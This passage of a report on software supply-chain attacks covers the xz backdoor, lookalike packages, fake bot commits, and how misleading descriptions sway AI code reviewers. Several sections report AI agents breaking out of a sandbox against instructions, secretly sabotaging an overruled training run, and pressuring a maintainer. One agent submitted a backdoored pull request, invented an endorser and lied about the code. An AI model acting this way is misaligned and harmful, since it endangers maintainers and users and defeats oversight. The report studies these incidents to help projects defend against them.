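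Meanwhile, Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, had started to report errors on Red Hat's distributions. Jia Tan committed a supposed fix on March 8. The change that actually dealt with the errors came on March 9, when Jia Tan replaced the test files, saying the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Again, a reviewer could have asked for the means to reproduce the files. Version 5.6.1 was also released on March 9, and Debian's development version adopted it on March 27.

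Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had noticed that ssh logins on Debian were using too much processor time. He measured 0.8 seconds for a refused login instead of 0.3. He had also seen the Valgrind errors. These symptoms, rather than code review, led him to the backdoor. He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem to xz itself. He warned Debian privately on March 28 and the public a day later, when the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

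Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits to XZ Utils, all from 2024. The changes that gave Jia Tan trust or control began earlier and were easier to see. By the end of January 2024, Jia Tan had commit rights, handled the releases and the website, and received the fuzzing reports and some of the bug reports. A reviewer who kept track could have listed all of this, but the same list would describe an ordinary successor taking over from a tired maintainer.

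### Strangers who offered to fix unnamed vulnerabilities

Two weeks after Freund's disclosure, two foundations that support open-source projects warned that the xz attack might not be unique. In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024) described a series of similar emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects. The emails had different names but overlapping GitHub-associated addresses. The senders urged the foundation to update a popular project to "address any critical vulnerabilities" without specifying any. They wanted to become maintainers, though they had done little for the project before.

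OpenJS gave none of them access. Its staff noticed a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and reported their concerns to OpenJS leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

The foundations called this a credible takeover attempt, but in their alert they didn't identify the senders or show what the senders would have done with the access. The main evidence that they were attackers is the resemblance to xz. Refusing was right either way, because someone who knows of a vulnerability can report it privately or send a patch without maintainer rights. The emails contained no specific flaw to confirm or diff to review, and the only reason they gave for granting those rights was a security claim.

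Besides requests like this, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam list warning signs such as endorsements from other unknown people, unreadable files in a pull request, unusual build steps, and urgency that pushes a maintainer to skip a check. Some of these also describe ordinary newcomers. A first-time contributor is unknown by definition, and someone reporting a real vulnerability has good reason to hurry. The signs are more useful when they accompany a request for access.

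The alert also recommends that a second developer review changes, even when they come from a maintainer. This is sensible, but xz had two active maintainers and one was the attacker. The foundations say their advice won't stop a persistent attempt of this kind.

### AI agents and the limits on their own work

The definition also applies to patches that AI agents write, and it doesn't require deciding whether an agent can have a motive. Ordinary project files often set an agent's limits, including the tests its work must pass, the commands it may run, and the instructions for the AI reviewer. For example, a coding agent that edits Copilot's review instructions changes how Copilot reviews that agent's patch. Such edits can be innocent, since a test may be wrong or an agent may lack a permission that its task requires.

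OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an agent can get around such limits without proposing to change them. OpenAI had an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped at a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one evaluation, the task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The contest's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub, but OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened the pull request.

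The patch was good, and several later record-setting entries built on its method. A contest reviewer would have had no reason to suspect that its author had broken out of a sandbox to submit it, because the problem, like the one in xz's release files, was outside the diff.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and added a monitor that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions. OpenAI explained that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Jia Tan's two and a half years of contributions followed a similar pattern. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. They missed some minor cases, including one in which the model had started a second coding agent with wider permissions than the job needed.

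The agents in these incidents were working on tasks, and none submitted a patch for review that changed a limit. The incidents show that an agent may push against its restrictions to finish a task, but they are weak evidence of how often one would propose loosening them.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, studied unauthorized changes to code and configuration, though only in simulations. In one, an agent at a fictional AI lab had objected to a training run that would alter a model's internal workings, and the project lead had overruled the objection. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 trials and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 made one hidden change, and the other ten models made none. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed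 the run in 13 trials but told the team.

Even the open cases count as self-serving changes, because the agent took a veto that the team had refused it. The hidden ones are worse for a reviewer, since the agent's report is part of what the reviewer reads. In the trial the researchers describe most fully, Gemini reported a successful run and left out its own change. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether the summary had omitted any. Direct questions had not worked as well on Jia Tan, who gave Collin no clear answer about a harmless error.

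The rates aren't estimates for real projects, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of Gemini's 20 trials, its output also included a remark that it might be in a test. The researchers do mention one real incident, in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected an agent's pull request and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. One attacker probably invented Collin's critics, and an agent can now apply that kind of pressure by itself.

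### A contributor who should have more access

A definition of self-serving patches that ignores motive will also cover legitimate requests. In *Add Eduard Zingerman to auto CC list for libbpf*, Zingerman, a maintainer of the Linux library libbpf, asked OSS-Fuzz to copy him on its reports about the library because he couldn't open two of them. Like Jia Tan, he was requesting early knowledge of flaws, so the change is self-serving by the definition. Refusing it would still have been a mistake, since a maintainer who can't read a bug report will struggle to fix the bug.

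The label is still useful if a reviewer treats it as a reason to ask more questions, not as a verdict. Zingerman named the two reports he needed, and the project's own records could confirm his role. He also asked to be added to a list of recipients, which would not displace anyone already on it. By contrast, Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan had replaced Collin's address with their own in xz's bug report template. Replacing a contact gives a patch's author more control than adding one, though a project has to replace a contact who has left.

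Asking these questions would not have stopped Jia Tan in March 2023. They had commit rights, a public endorsement from Collin and more than a year of sound patches, and a co-maintainer has an obvious reason to receive bug reports. Przymus and Durieux accept that telling such an attacker from a keen contributor remains very hard. But a project can limit the harm from trusting the wrong person. Collin had kept sole control of Tukaani's main website and its own copy of the code, so he could still publish a statement and start repairing xz after GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and disabled the repositories.

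## False names: lookalike packages, impersonated accounts and invented endorsers

Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of xz's maintainer, Lasse Collin. An attacker can save that time by falsely attaching the name of a trusted package, tool or person to a patch, so that people accept it because of the name. The accounts that pressed Collin to hand over xz probably did something similar by posing as ordinary users. A reviewer who is fooled this way may have skipped the diff, rather than misread it, because the name looked familiar.

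### Packages with misleading names

Attackers can easily imitate a trusted package's name. Developers download packages from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. According to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first uploads.

In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a malicious package under a name one or two characters away from a popular one, such as "colourama" for "colorama", and waits for someone to mistype or misread the real name. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a package on a public registry under the exact name of one that a company keeps only on its own servers, and the company's tools may fetch the public one instead. In an account takeover, the attacker gains control of a real publisher's account and releases a malicious version of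 the real package, so both the name and the publisher look right.

In slopsquatting, the newest variant, an attacker registers package names that AI models sometimes make up when they write code. Churilov gave five models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. All five models made up 104 names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

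Only 25 of the 2,282 package names that the models invented were registered within about six months, but at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't test agents that can look up a name before using it. Such agents will probably invent fewer names, but a lookup won't help much once an attacker has registered the name.

Small models that run on a developer's own computer may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names (21.7%) from such models as hallucinated. About half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, but the classifier had flagged them for suspicious metadata, so closer to 11% of the 823 names were unregistered.

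Two security companies' counts of new malicious packages in 2025 differ by a factor of about 45, so neither is much use as an estimate of the total. Sonatype found 454,648, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. ReversingLabs found a little over 10,000, with 90% of the malicious activity on npm, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Neither company counted how many pull requests would add such a package, which would matter more to a reviewer.

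The trend in typosquatting is also unclear. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), a study of 4,456 malicious packages, lists typosquatting and dependency confusion among the three dominant methods. But ReversingLabs says attackers have since moved from simple typosquatting toward targeting the development process directly.

A similar name alone is weak evidence of an attack. In *ConfuGuard*, Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) examined 601 packages with suspicious names but no detected malware. They judged 464 harmless and believed the other 137 were intended for later attacks. In a separate set of 240 npm packages known to be malicious, 32 had been available for at least five days before the attacker added the malware, so a reviewer who inspected one of them during that time would have found no malware.

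### What to check in a dependency "security upgrade"

Suppose someone opens a pull request to the online shop and says it replaces a vulnerable library with a patched release. The whole diff may be one line in the shop's list of dependencies, so the reviewer has to find out exactly what that line will download.

The package name has to match the one that the library's own developers give, because the obvious name can be wrong. For example, the Haystack project now publishes its Python package as "haystack-ai", and *Names Can Hurt* lists "haystack" as suspicious. The publisher matters when a patch switches to a new package, such as a supposed successor to an abandoned one. The original project's developers can often confirm whether they endorse the successor.

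An attack in March 2026 shows why the version needs its own check. According to *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), North Korean attackers tricked a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million weekly downloads, and used the maintainer's account to publish versions with a malicious dependency. The package name and the publisher's account were both correct. npm removed the bad versions within three hours, so a project that waited a day before upgrading would have avoided them.

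GitHub has since added a delay of this kind to Dependabot, its tool for keeping dependencies up to date. Dependabot now waits until a release is three days old before proposing a routine update. Security updates are exempt and still open immediately so that fixes aren't late (GitHub, 2026). The exemption is reasonable for Dependabot, which acts on published advisories. A stranger's pull request may offer only the stranger's word that the upgrade is urgent, so a reviewer can ask for the advisory and check that it lists this version as the fix.

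The source is the registry or repository that the code comes from. Dependency confusion succeeds because a familiar name leads to the wrong registry. Even in the right repository, someone can move a version label to different code. In May 2026 attackers moved every version label of a popular GitHub add-on to a malicious commit, as The Hacker News reported in *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026). Projects that referred to the add-on by label could then run the attackers' code without any change to their own files. Referring to an exact commit instead of a label avoids this.

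An honest submitter may still pick a bad package. Vanderlee and Carrera mention an AI coding agent that co-authored a commit adding a malicious package to a legitimate cryptocurrency trading project.

### Language models as detectors of malicious updates

A more direct check is to read the new version of the package. *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm* (Wyss, Tassio and colleagues, RAID security conference, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. A program reduced each update to its new code, standardizing variable names and dropping comments. A model then read the result and judged whether the update was malicious.

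The malicious samples were 46 updates from past attacks and 163 copies of well-known packages with malware added. For comparison, the researchers ran RogueOne, a static analysis tool, on the past attacks but not the copies. They also ran all the detectors on 2,000 ordinary updates, which they assumed were harmless. The table leaves out the samples that RogueOne failed to process.

| Detector | Malicious samples flagged | Ordinary updates flagged |
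|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 209 of 209 | 8 of 2,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 209 of 209 | 16 of 2,000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 209 of 209 | 75 of 2,000 |
| RogueOne | 39 of 44 | 124 of 1,840 |

Perfect recall on 209 samples is limited evidence of the models' ability, since the 163 copies seem to come from one campaign and run similar scripts. The other attacks were already public, so the models may have been trained on some of them. The false positive rates are more informative. GPT-4o's was only 0.4%, but at that rate it would wrongly flag about 2,700 of the roughly 674,000 updates npm receives each month.

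The researchers also ran GPT-4o on 7,661 new updates to popular packages over almost three months, and it flagged seven. Three were false alarms. The other four were versions of a video downloader whose disguised code looked suspicious but contained nothing clearly malicious. The trial showed that the workload is manageable, but it didn't show that the model catches new attacks.

The trial also skipped updates that changed no code or scripts, because a changed dependency was expected to get its own check. But that check covered only packages with more than 100,000 weekly downloads, and a package an attacker has just created has hardly any. So the trial could have missed an attack like the one on axios if the update changed only the list of dependencies.

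All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But Wyss and colleagues also rewrote two kinds of attack to look more ordinary and eventually got both past every model. Adding instructions to call the update harmless didn't work, because every model treated the instructions themselves as a sign of malice.

### Commits that imitated Dependabot

In July 2023 someone added malicious code to hundreds of GitHub repositories under Dependabot's name, with the commit message "fix". The code stole the projects' stored credentials and the passwords that visitors typed into their websites. *Surprise*, the security company Checkmarx's account of the attack, says that many developers don't check what Dependabot has changed. Dependabot mostly does security maintenance, so its name suggested a security benefit even though the commit message didn't mention one.

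Accounts differ on whether anyone reviewed these commits. CNCF TAG Security's *Fake Dependabot commits*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks, says that maintainers merged them, but also that the attackers stole access tokens to push commits directly. Checkmarx, which spoke to victims, describes only the stolen tokens. If Checkmarx is right, the false name made commits that were already in the project look routine, rather than persuading anyone to approve them. Checkmarx noticed the commits only about two weeks later.

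In a larger attack on May 18, 2026, known as Megalodon, an attacker pushed 5,718 malicious commits to 5,561 repositories in about six hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The commits used invented author names such as "build-bot" and "ci-bot", which imitated a kind of tool rather than a particular one. They changed the scripts that run each project's automated checks so that the scripts sent the project's credentials to the attacker.

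One maintainer then published several versions of an npm package from the repository without noticing that it had been altered. SecurityWeek (2026) quotes the security company SafeDep as saying that the attacker never touched the maintainer's npm account. Anyone who checked the package's name and publisher would have found both correct, because the real publisher had released it.

### The AI Security Institute incident

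In July 2026 an AI agent invented a person to vouch for its own patch. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could break into two simulated computer networks, using seven models over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

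These figures don't show how much more likely one model is than the other to behave this way. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI didn't establish that the two models were tested under the same conditions.

#### The pull request

That agent's run lasted 34.5 hours. It searched the internet for terms from the fictional exercise, and chance matches led it to two real developers unconnected to AISI. It concluded that a machine in the simulated network would automatically install an update to software one of them maintained, and that malicious code in that software would let the agent in. Gooding writes in *UK Cyber Test*, on the security company Socket's site, that the agent studied the developers' activity and created accounts under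 false identities.

The agent then opened a pull request to a public project called myNetwork. It combined a working fix for a crash with hidden code that would have installed malware. The title described only the crash fix and made no security claim, so the incident can't show whether such a claim would have been better cover. As with the hypocrite commits, a reviewer who confirmed that the fix worked would have learned nothing about the rest of the diff.

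#### The people who stopped it

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, commented on the pull request to warn that it contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies him and describes the argument that followed. The agent denied this, altered the code and its earlier posts, and later said the malicious part was left over from private testing. It kept asking the maintainer to merge.

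The agent behind the first account then commented from a second one, posing as a user of myNetwork who had reviewed the code and found no malware. Its reasoning shows that it timed this comment to look independent. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the first account thanked the second for its "independent verification."

Demir told Reuters that he didn't realize he was arguing with an AI, and that its replies made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The test briefly gave the agent access to that environment, but the agent didn't break out or obtain any credentials. The maintainer agreed with Demir and closed the pull request.

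Two accounts supported the patch and one stranger, Demir, opposed it, so a count of opinions would have favoured the patch. Like the two accounts, Demir had no evident standing in the project, but he made a specific claim about what the code did, and the maintainer could check it.

The agent tried other ways to gain trust. It emailed both developers under invented names. It hid instructions for AI coding agents in a bug report, which Demir also found, and left a fake bot message saying the pull request was approved and only needed merging. An AI reviewer that reads a project's discussions for context could see messages like these and should treat them as claims by whoever posted them.

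AISI learned of the attack on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant rather than any technical barrier.

#### AISI's caveats

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse, a configuration the public can't get. The agents didn't break out of their sandbox, and nobody had told them not to deceive people or which uses of the internet were off limits. In the two most serious runs, including this one, an error in the prompt also ruled out the intended way into the simulated network. AISI thinks such near-impossible tasks probably encourage transgressive solutions, but notes that some agents misbehaved even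 with correct instructions.

The agent's beliefs are also unclear, because its reasoning sometimes suggested that it knew it was acting in the real world and sometimes that it thought everything was part of the test.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. AISI says it hadn't expected behaviour this extensive or severe. The two reactions are compatible because the setup explains how the agents could reach real people, but not why one of them invented an endorser. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, because there are so few cases and they arose under unusual conditions.

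Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package to PyPI during a separate Anthropic test. According to Gooding, the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. Unlike at myNetwork, nobody had to approve a pull request first.

### What identity and provenance records prove

The author name on a commit proves almost nothing about who wrote it. Git, which records commits, accepts any name and email address a user enters, and GitHub uses the email address to link the commit to an account. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues studied 50,328 critical projects in *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* and found that attackers could abuse the contribution process in 85.9% of them to make accounts or changes look more trustworthy.

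A signed commit is better evidence. The author signs with a private key, and GitHub marks the commit "Verified" if the signature matches a key registered to the account. This shows that someone with access to the key signed this change. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) notes that a valid signature doesn't prove who wrote the code, since an attacker can steal a key and an insider can misuse one.

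A reviewer can infer little from a missing signature, because most developers don't sign their commits. Holtgrave and colleagues found that 95.4% of users had never signed one. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) found that about 10% of commits in 60 popular repositories were verified. The share was 28% in security projects and under 3% in machine learning projects. GitHub doesn't label unsigned commits by default, but developers can choose to have unsigned commits under their name marked "Unverified", which makes impersonation easier to spot.

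Verifying a person's legal identity would make invented endorsers harder to create and give a project someone to hold responsible, but it would not show whether a patch is correct. The Minnesota researchers were real people at a real university, and even some of the patches they submitted in good faith were wrong.

A provenance record for a finished package states which repository the code came from and which system built it, and the build system signs the record. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project behind SLSA, a widely used standard for these records, says they work well against dependency confusion because an impostor can't produce a record that points to the real project's repository.

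The same article explains how provenance records failed to protect TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files across 42 of its packages, all with valid provenance. They had run their own code inside TanStack's real build process, so the records correctly named the repository and the build system. SLSA says that a build system meeting its stricter level, which isolates builds from one another and from the signing credentials, would have blocked this attack. Both build runs that published the packages ended in failure, but the usual tools for checking provenance don't check whether a run succeeded.

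SLSA also describes a defence in which someone else builds the package independently from the same source and compares the results. Where a project's builds are exactly repeatable, this would expose tampering like TanStack's. It wouldn't have helped myNetwork's users if the maintainer had merged the agent's patch, because the malicious code would then have been in the source, and an independent rebuild would have reproduced it.

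## How the description of a patch changes an AI reviewer's verdict

A signature or provenance record can show where a patch came from, but someone still has to judge the code. An AI reviewer has usually read the title and description before it judges the diff. Researchers have measured the effect of this by giving AI reviewers the same code with different accompanying text. The effect is often large, but it varies between models and kinds of claim, and one experiment found no significant effect.

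### Framing, reputation and earlier verdicts

A framing effect occurs when a reviewer's verdict on the same code changes with how the patch is presented. The term comes from psychology. In one experiment, women were far more likely to start examining their breasts if they read about the dangers of not doing so than if they read about the equivalent benefits.

In the halo effect, a good impression of someone in one respect improves judgments of them in others. Army officers, for example, rated physically attractive soldiers as more intelligent and dependable. In code review, an author's good reputation can improve the reviewer's judgment of their code. Anchoring is a related effect in which the first information people see pulls their later judgments toward it. People who had just seen the random number 65 guessed that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while people who had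 seen 10 guessed 25%. An earlier verdict on the same code may anchor a reviewer in this way.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives these examples and treats the three effects separately. It uses "framing" only for the wording of the request to the reviewer. In the wider sense, framing covers anything about how a patch is presented, including reputation and earlier verdicts.

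A misleading description makes a claim about the code, whereas in prompt injection someone plants instructions to the model in material that it reads. A project can tell its reviewer never to obey text in a pull request, and filters can catch some planted instructions. But authors' names, commit messages and earlier test results belong in a pull request, as Shahriar and colleagues point out, so their presence isn't suspicious.

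### SEVRA-BENCH: one bad patch, 15 descriptions

Melo and colleagues built SEVRA-BENCH, released in June 2026, to measure how often AI reviewers approve a bad patch when the attacker also writes the description. They started with 150 real fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities. For each one, they made a patch that reversed the fix and reopened the vulnerability. Two language models then wrote titles and descriptions in 15 misleading styles, divided into four groups, which produced 2,250 pull requests.

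| What the description relies on | Example | What a reviewer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The diff | The patch only tidies the code | Whether the changed lines match the claim |
| The rest of the repository | The deleted check was redundant | Whether another check really exists |
| Evidence from outside | The team has already approved this change | Records that the reviewer can't open |
| The reader's attention or sympathy | The change is urgent | The code, since the description offers no evidence |

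The researchers put the pull requests on a private server that works much like GitHub, where each reviewer could read files, search the code, comment and approve. They collapsed each project's history so that reviewers couldn't look up the original fix. The instructions asked for a review and a decision but didn't mention security, because the researchers wanted to see whether reviewers would raise it themselves.

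Many of the 2,250 pull requests were easy to reject. To save money and focus on harder cases, the researchers first ran two cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, and kept only the 1,062 pull requests that at least one of them approved. They then tested eight reviewers, including these two models, on the remaining pull requests.

Keeping only pull requests that at least one of the two models had already wrongly approved lowers those models' scores. It guaranteed that their average approval rate on this set in the first run would be at least 50%. The set is probably harder than average for the other six reviewers too, though it wasn't chosen from their mistakes. So none of the rejection rates estimates how often a reviewer would catch bad patches in general.

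The filter also affects comparisons between description styles. It removed more pull requests from the styles that were easy to see through, and those that remained presumably had flaws that were hard to spot. The real gap between weak and strong deceptions may therefore be wider than the results suggest.

### Claims that reviewers couldn't check

Reviewers deferred most to descriptions that relied on outside evidence, accepting their claims without checking them. Two of the most effective claims were that the team had already approved the change and that another package required it. With those descriptions, the weaker reviewers rejected less than 35% of the bad patches. False reports of an ordinary bug were also effective. The three strongest reviewers, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, rejected roughly 70% or more of the bad patches whatever the style of description.

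Some reviewers approved diffs that they recognised as dangerous when the description was different. Of the code changes that GLM-5 approved when the description cited an earlier approval, it rejected more than 80% under other descriptions. It rejected one diff for "removing critical security features under false pretenses" but approved the same diff as a correct cleanup when it came with a different description. Each reviewer saw each pull request only once, so chance may explain some of these reversals, but probably not most of them.

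Reviewers did better when the diff contradicted the description. Even GPT-5.4-nano often noticed when a description mentioned new tests and the diff contained none. This check takes little skill because the reviewer only has to compare the changes described with the changes in the diff.

Claims about the rest of the repository are more worrying, because the reviewers had the tools to check them and often didn't. A typical review noted the deleted check, repeated the author's explanation that another part of the repository did the same job, and approved the patch without looking for that part. Kimi K2.5 was especially prone to this. Its comments could read like a competent summary of the change, which might mislead a person who relied on them.

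The effects of pressure and jargon varied by model. When the description appealed to customers' suffering, Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of the bad patches, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reasoned at greater length and rejected 80%. A description that fails to mislead one model may still mislead another.

### Why false claims of hardening did worst

False claims of hardening were the least effective style overall. Even the weaker reviewers rejected around half of those patches or slightly more.

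Every patch in SEVRA-BENCH reversed a fix, and many visibly deleted a protection. In those patches, a description that promised stronger security contradicted the diff, so the results don't show that AI reviewers are wary of security claims in general. Melo and colleagues similarly note that such a claim is less persuasive when the diff visibly removes code that cleans input.

So the result applies to patches that weaken security clumsily. It is little evidence of how reviewers would handle a change like the one that disabled xz's sandbox, which looked like a repair. It also doesn't cover incomplete fixes, where the security claim is partly true. The weaker reviewers still approved close to half of the patches whose descriptions didn't match their code, partly because of the filter.

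### What the stronger reviewers did differently

GPT-5.5 used its tools heavily and rejected many patches because the description didn't match the code. But heavy tool use alone didn't make a model a strong reviewer. DeepSeek V4-Flash had the highest median number of tool calls but was among the weaker reviewers, and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected about as many patches as GPT-5.5 with far fewer calls.

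The two leading reviewers, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had similar results, but Opus 4.7 described the pull request as deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. This suggests that a reviewer can reject a bad patch without judging the submitter's motives.

The type of flaw also mattered. For SQL injection, both models usually rejected the patch and named the security problem, but for use-after-free errors, Opus 4.7 did so in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%. These low rates are partly due to strict scoring. Reviewers often described the faulty use of memory correctly but got no credit because they didn't explain how an attacker could benefit.

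SEVRA-BENCH contains only bad patches, so a reviewer that rejected everything would score 100%. The rejection rates therefore can't show whether Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are good at spotting bad patches or are just strict. The benchmark also has no honest descriptions, so it can be used to compare misleading descriptions with each other, but not to measure how much worse reviewers do with them than with honest ones.

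### Does a reassuring context make reviewers worse, or just more lenient?

Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code from real projects, along with the repaired version of each, and asked whether each piece was safe. They also used about 2,200 vulnerable samples in Java and Python. They kept the code in each sample the same and changed whether the text around it was reassuring or alarming.

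| Effect | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The request stresses the benefit of recognising safe code, or asks whether the code follows security guidelines | The request stresses the cost of missing a flaw, or asks for violations | 33.2% |
| Anchoring | An earlier check found the code safe | An earlier check found a problem | 23.5% |
| Halo | A senior engineer or long-standing contributor wrote it | A new junior developer or first-time contributor wrote it | 18.4% |

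Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that a model flags. The gaps are percentages of each model's recall with a neutral request, not percentage points. If a model flags 60 of 100 vulnerable samples with a neutral request, a gap of 33.2% means that it flags about 20 more with the alarming words than with the reassuring ones.

The wording of the request, which a project normally writes itself, had the largest effect. In the C and C++ tests, stressing the benefit of recognising safe code cut recall by about 25 percentage points compared with a neutral request. Stressing the consequences of missing a flaw barely changed recall, and asking for violations raised it by about 16 points.

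Those extra catches came with extra false alarms. Across the C and C++ tests, the false positive rate, the share of sound samples that a model flags, rose and fell almost exactly in step with recall. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob because the wording changed how often a model flagged code but didn't improve how well it distinguished vulnerable code from sound code.

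Half of the samples were vulnerable, so a model that flagged code at random would have a precision of about 0.5. These models did hardly better, even with a neutral request. The experiment therefore shows how reassurance affects reviewers that can barely tell flawed code from repaired code. A reviewer that understood the code better might be swayed less. The study's results support this, because an author's reputation shifted recall about half as much for flaws with a recognisable pattern as for flaws that require following a program's logic.

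#### Reputation

The effect of reputation varied widely between models. The five open models were roughly six times as susceptible as the three commercial ones. Llama 3.3's detection rate for C and C++ flaws was 46 percentage points higher when the author was described as a newcomer with a poor record on performance than as a veteran with a good one, though performance has nothing to do with security.

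When the attribution did concern security, attribution to a senior engineer lowered recall in most of the open models more than attribution to a junior developer raised it. The effect seemed to come from deference to expertise rather than suspicion of inexperience.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of less than one percentage point, but it missed 12 flaws only when the senior engineer was the author and 15 others only when the junior developer was. These differences nearly cancelled out, so a small average gap doesn't prove that reputation doesn't affect a model. Some of the differences may be random, though.

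By contrast, GPT 5.2 flagged more of the vulnerable samples when the code was attributed to a security expert. This was only a small improvement. It flagged nine vulnerable samples that it had missed in the other conditions, but identified the real flaw in only two of them.

#### Could the models be using reputation sensibly?

Shahriar and colleagues mostly reject the idea that models can be right to treat a junior developer's code differently because it may deserve a closer look. They argue that a closer look at sound code should find nothing wrong. But false alarms rose almost as much as detections, and models often justified the false alarms with flaws that didn't exist.

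This is good evidence that the reviewer didn't inspect the code more closely, but it may have had a sensible reason to lower its threshold for flagging code. A reviewer that expects more flaws in beginners' code has some reason to flag more of it when the code is hard to judge, which would also raise both detections and false alarms. Inventing a flaw to justify flagging the code is a separate failure.

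A more practical reason not to rely on reputation in a pull request is that the submitter often supplies it. The agent that attacked myNetwork, for example, invented its own endorser. A reputation might be useful evidence when a project has confirmed it independently, but the models in this experiment were given only a sentence about it.

### Flags on files that were already fixed

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, ran a related experiment on whole files. They gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 fixed ones, with a median length of 707 lines. Some requests were neutral, and others suggested or asserted that the file did or did not have a vulnerability. The table compares the neutral request with the one asserting that a particular kind of vulnerability was absent.

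| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, told secure | Fixed files flagged, neutral | Fixed files flagged, told secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
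| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

With the neutral request, five of the six models flagged at least 88% of the files that developers had already fixed. They also flagged over 95% of the vulnerable files, so a flag was weak evidence that a file was vulnerable. Telling a model to expect a vulnerability usually had little effect, because it already flagged almost every file.

The researchers checked 240 of the flags on fixed files by hand and found that 75% were false alarms. The rest pointed to real bugs other than the one the developers had fixed. For Claude Opus 4.5, more than half of the checked flags pointed to real bugs, so its actual false positive rate was well below the 88% in the table.

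GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost stopped flagging files when the request asserted that the code was secure. For the two newest models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, a larger share of the flags on vulnerable files identified the actual vulnerability when the request made this false assurance. The share rose from 42% with the neutral request to 59% for Sonnet, and from 54% to 62% for Opus.

Multiplying these shares by the flag rates suggests that Sonnet found the actual vulnerability in about 41% of the files before the assurance and 44% after it, and Opus in about 52% and 55%. The assurance therefore seems to have removed mostly irrelevant or mistaken flags. A drop in flags can overstate how much understanding a reviewer loses, at least in stronger models. False assurances can still do harm, because a merge may depend on whether the reviewer objects at all, even for the wrong reason.

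Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested deployed review tools and found that a tool that resists a deceptive description at first may still accept the patch if the submitter persists.

### Thornton's test of misleading comments

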